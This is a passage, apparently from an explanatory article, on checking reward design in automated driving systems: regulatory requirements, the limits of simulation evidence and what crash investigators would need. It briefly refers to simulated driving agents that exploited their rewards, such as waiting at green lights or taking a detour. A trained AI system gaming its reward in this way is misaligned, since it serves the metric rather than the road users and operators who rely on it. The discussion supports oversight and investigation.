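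UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, whatever reward it was trained on. A developer whose system meets this requirement on a test track still has reason to examine the reward, because a track can reproduce only a few situations.

The driving failures described earlier, including Roach waiting at green lights and the Tartu car's detour, all happened in simulation, so they are not evidence about crashes on public roads. Aggressive driving by a real car would not by itself show that its reward terms interact. The car might cut in because it learned from human drivers who do so, it misjudged another car's speed, or one reward weight was too large.

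To trace a crash to an interaction between reward terms, investigators would need the trained policy, the sensor records and the full reward, including its discount factor. They could then recreate the scene and run the tests from the previous section. An outside investigator could do very little of this without the company's cooperation.
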